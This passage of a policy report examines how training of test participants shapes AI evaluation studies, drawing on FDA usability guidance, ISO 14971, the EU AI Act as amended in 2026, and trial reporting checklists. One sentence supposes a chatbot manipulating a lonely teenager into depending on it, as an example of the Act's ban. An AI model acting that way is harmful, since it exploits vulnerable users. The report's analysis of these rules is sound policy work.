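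A null result needs similar care, even with excellent users. Researchers usually have to restrict participants to one way of reaching the goal, and an interviewee warned that finding no uplift with that method doesn't rule out uplift with others.

The comparison group is changing as well, because fewer people now search the internet without AI summaries. Both of the larger biology studies had to keep these summaries out of the control group's searches. If researchers instead let the control group use last year's AI, each new model may seem to add very little even as the total gain grows, which one interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose the success rate without AI is 5%, and each of five successive models raises it by two percentage points. Studies comparing each model with the one before would find an uplift of only two points each time, although the success rate had tripled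 to 15%.

Comparing the new model with older ones is still the right test for a company that wants to know what its release would add to the tools people already have. But a government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has increased the danger needs a control group that doesn't use AI.

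## What do regulators and reporting standards ask for?

Makers of medical devices had to decide whether to train their test participants years before ChatGPT appeared. In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends giving participants the training that real users will get, much like the as-deployed condition. This is guidance rather than law, so companies may use another method if it meets the legal requirements.

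### How the FDA wants companies to test devices

Towards the end of development, a company asks people who resemble the intended users to carry out every critical task, meaning any task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They usually do this in a simulation, for example on a manikin. The FDA wants them to behave as naturally as possible. Participants get a manual if real users would have one, but nobody tells them to read it. Researchers can't ask them to think aloud, because real users don't. The company's own employees normally can't take part.

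The content, format and delivery method of participants' training have to match what customers will get, as far as practicable. If the training differs, the FDA considers the test invalid. If a company expects most or all users to get little or no training, it should not train the participants.

Participants also shouldn't start the test straight after the lesson, because people forget what they learned. The FDA accepts an hour's break, such as lunch, in some cases and recommends a day or more in others, particularly when forgetting could be dangerous. Real users may wait much longer. According to *Training Decay Selection for Usability Validation*, manufacturers typically simulate gaps of days or weeks with shorter ones, so their tests may overestimate how much users will remember. Many AI experiments allow even less time to forget, because they teach and test people in the same session.

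The FDA recommends testing a device with at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and it treats laypeople and health professionals as separate groups. These tests are meant to find mistakes that a better design could prevent, and they are too small to measure how much a device helps. If one user in ten makes a certain mistake, a test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If only one user in 100 makes it, the chance is 14%. A mistake that rare could still harm many people if millions use the product, so the developer of a popular chatbot would need a larger test, records of real use, or both.

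The FDA revised its guidance on 3 August 2026. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision updates terminology but does not fundamentally change what the agency expects from these tests. Several definitions now more closely follow IEC 62366-1, the international standard for usability engineering, which is the process of designing and testing devices so that people can use them safely. Johner Institute lists IEC 62366-1 among the standards that the FDA recognizes.

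Research Collective, a consultancy, notes that the revised definition of a device's user interface includes training materials, along with controls, displays and alarms. A company that changes its training has changed part of the product. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Submissions*, describes a companion document from May 2026 in which a change to training is one of the things that can lead to a need for new test results when a company modifies a device.

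### One device for hospitals and one for the public

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that reads patients' records and suggests when a nurse should call a doctor, and every hospital gives its nurses a 40-minute lesson before switching the system on. The company would give at least 15 nurses the same lesson, with the same sort of trainer, and then test them. It would probably wait a day or more between the lesson and the test, since a nurse may not see an alert until days after the lesson. The test scenarios should include a patient whom the system wrongly reports as stable, because the FDA wants companies to consider rare situations in which a mistake could be serious.

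Temporary nurses may work on the ward without having had the lesson. The FDA treats users as separate groups if differences in knowledge or experience could affect how they use the device. The company should therefore probably also test 15 temporary nurses without giving them the lesson.

Now suppose the company turns the same technology into a phone app for parents of children with a fever. The app opens with a two-minute video that people can skip. The test participants would be untrained parents, who could also skip the video. An hour's lesson from a children's nurse might help them use the app more safely, but it would invalidate the test because parents who download the app won't get that lesson.

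How many times participants try a device also depends on how people will use it. For over-the-counter defibrillators, the FDA wants only one session, because further attempts would be irrelevant to someone facing an emergency. It allows repeated attempts with devices that people use often and need time to learn. A parent who opens the fever app for the first time at three in the morning is more like the defibrillator user.

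The rule is harder to apply when only some users get training, such as when half of the parents see a demonstration at a clinic. Outsourced Pharma (2018), a trade publication, advises companies to use a training video in the test only if they plan to give it to every user. This is stricter than the FDA's wording, but it protects the parents who never see the demonstration. A company that tested only parents who had seen it, or reported one average for everybody, could miss the mistakes of those who had not.

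### When a developer says that users need education

Safety engineers rank ways of reducing a risk in order of preference. The FDA takes its ranking from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The chatbot examples in the table do not come from the standard.

| Order of preference | Example for a medical device | Possible equivalent for a health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
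| 1. Safe design | A connector that can't fit the wrong part | Asking how suddenly a headache began before giving advice |
| 2. Protective measures | An alert when the battery is low | Showing the emergency number when someone describes signs of a stroke |
| 3. Information for safety | Cautions in the manual, or training | A general note that the chatbot makes mistakes, or a lesson |

Training and manuals come last because people may forget their training and may not have the manual at hand. Another reason, from the automation experiments, is that people often don't check a system even when they know it makes mistakes. But if a new design can't remove a danger completely, the FDA says the company should also give users enough information to avoid it.

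When a device does badly with untrained users, its maker must first consider whether it could change the design. If the maker still wants to rely on "additional training", it needs data showing that the training reduces the risk to an acceptable level. In practice, the company would give new participants the lesson in the form that customers will get, wait, and then test them. It would be sensible to ask the same of AI developers who say that users need education, because lessons can have unexpected effects. The Estonian pupils' text on how ChatGPT fails made them reject more good advice without clearly reducing their overreliance.

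The lesson also has to reach the people who need it. Suppose 20% of users make a dangerous mistake, and a lesson halves that share among those who take it. If only 5% of users take it, the overall share falls to 19.5%. A design change that prevented one in ten of these mistakes across all users would lower the share to 18%.

The order of preference is harder to follow for a chatbot than for a syringe pump. A pump has one purpose, so its maker can list the critical tasks, but people ask chatbots about almost anything, so no developer can design out every danger. Safer designs can also create new problems. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would miss no brain bleeds, but it would waste a lot of time and money. The FDA's examples of safe design include automating tasks that people often get wrong, which can lead to automation bias. The agency therefore wants companies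 to test their chosen measures, including new designs, for new hazards.

These rules apply only to medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally one, even if many people ask it about their health.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is legally binding and covers AI in general. Its most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act gives separate duties to providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, who use one in their work. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote some of these duties and postponed others. It has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

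| Article | Who must act | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All providers and deployers | Support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (weaker wording since July 2026) |
| 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Manage risks, taking users' likely training into account | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make effective human oversight possible | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
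| 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to competent, trained people | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Make sure people know that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |

The earlier of the two future dates is for AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, and the later one is for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

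Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives the current wording. Under Article 9, providers must reduce risks in almost the same order as device makers. They start with design, then add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and then provide information and, where appropriate, training. They must also consider the deployer's knowledge, experience and education, and "the training to be expected by the deployer", which presumably means the training a deployer can be expected to have. The provider of a recruitment system therefore shouldn't assume that every small firm employs somebody who understands statistics.

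Providers must also evaluate the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which means any use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. This is much broader than the deliberate misuse that uplift studies investigate. For example, a hurried manager might automatically reject applicants based on scores that the provider intended only as a guide. Tests with untrained users are a good way to discover such behaviour, because trained users may have just been told not to do it.

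However, Article 9 is less specific than the FDA's guidance. Providers must test high-risk systems before sale, using measures and thresholds they set in advance, but the article doesn't require users to take part or specify how much training they should have. A provider might therefore try to comply by testing the AI alone, which would have missed most of the failures in the Oxford trial. Technical standards could still add these requirements.

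Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Overseers must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Awareness alone may do little to prevent overreliance, since Vicente and Matute's participants often knew roughly how frequently the AI was wrong and still followed its mistakes. To find out whether oversight works, a provider would have to count how many of the AI's errors overseers catch.

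Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Once the rule applies, many people who use high-risk AI at work should have had some training. A study of such a system as deployed would then have to include that training.

### A weaker duty to teach AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It used to require providers and deployers to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendment relaxed the duty because, according to its preamble, a strict one did not suit every organization and burdened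 smaller companies in particular.

In *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), Lewis Silkin expects companies to comply by documenting their training and awareness programmes rather than certifying each person's competence. Such documents are weak evidence of safety, because a company can record that 500 employees watched a video without knowing whether any of them now notices more errors. Even the Pakistani physicians, with 20 hours of training, did worse when some of the AI's recommendations were wrong. A developer or employer that cites literacy training as a safeguard should test employees' decisions as well as count attendance.

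### What the Act requires of consumer chatbots

Most of these duties don't help somebody who uses a chatbot at home. Under the Act, people who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers, and Article 4 covers a company's staff, not its customers.

Whether a chatbot is high-risk depends largely on the purpose its provider offers it for. The provider's instructions and advertising both count as evidence of that purpose. A chatbot marketed as a tool for diagnosing illness could therefore be high-risk, while a general chatbot that people happen to ask about their symptoms usually would not be, even though both might give the same answer to the same untrained person.

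Article 50(1) applies to consumer chatbots and requires providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the amendment did not postpone this duty. The duty should prevent some deception but is unlikely to do much about wrong answers. Participants in the Oxford trial knew they were using an AI, and it did not help them recognize the right condition.

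The Act also prohibits AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This ban could apply to a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to depend on it. But applying it requires strong evidence of the product's effects on people, which is hard to get because developers rarely share their records.

None of the duties described here requires developers to test a general consumer chatbot with ordinary users before release. Bean and colleagues want such testing for health chatbots. Other EU laws on consumer protection and product safety still apply.

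### What researchers have to report

Many studies of AI users are never submitted to a regulator, so the researchers and the journals that publish their work decide what readers learn about the participants. Many medical journals expect articles to follow reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what to include.

CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items to the standard checklist for reporting randomized medical trials. Researchers are supposed to name the AI's intended users and state what expertise people needed to handle its input data. For a chatbot, this would presumably include skill in describing symptoms. But "expertise" could mean knowledge of medicine or of AI, so researchers might appear to satisfy the item by reporting only that the users were doctors.

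DECIDE-AI, a 2022 checklist for early, small-scale tests of AI that supports clinical decisions, is more explicit about training users. Researchers who follow it describe how they familiarized users with the system, including any training before the study, and report users' characteristics and how their performance changed with practice. Neither checklist has a separate item for the delay between training and testing, or for whether future users will get the same training.

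*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines, presented in 2026, for trials in any field. It recommends that researchers define the population they want to draw conclusions about, including whether its members are new to AI or AI-literate. It also recommends stating the tasks, organizations and AI systems for which they expect the result to hold. Researchers who followed this advice in a trial of physicians trained to use AI would not present the result as the effect of AI on physicians in general.

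The paper also sets a threshold for new causal claims of p = 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Several findings about AI lessons would not meet it, including trained law students' better grades (p = 0.027) and LLMimic's protection against persuasion (p = 0.045). The stricter threshold would make researchers more cautious about recommending a lesson after one small trial, but it would also require larger trials.

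In medicine, DECIDE-AI has an item on familiarization and training, so the paper's claim that existing frameworks give no guidance on documenting the instructions that users receive is too strong. The claim is fair for research outside medicine, where no equivalent checklist is in general use. STREAM, the proposed standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers participants' training only in a preliminary appendix.

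### What a study should disclose

Whichever guideline researchers follow, readers need five facts to work out whose use of AI a study has measured:

- what the researchers told or taught participants about the AI, preferably with the materials attached
- how long the teaching took
- how much time passed between the teaching and the test
- how much experience participants already had with this product and with similar ones
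- whether real users get the same instruction and, if not, what they get instead

If groups received different instruction, the researchers should give these details for each group. METR's first report on experienced programmers described the developers' training and their experience with similar tools, so both sides in the dispute over practice could check their arguments against data.

Researchers may not know what guidance real users will get, especially if the product is new. In that case, they can record what the developer offered new customers on the date of the test, such as a tutorial, a warning or nothing. This would also help later readers, because the company can change what it offers at any time.

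Researchers who gave participants no training should report that too, because otherwise readers can't tell whether there was no training or the researchers forgot to mention it. They should also report small amounts of training, such as the two practice reviews in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, though one sentence in the study's summary is enough.
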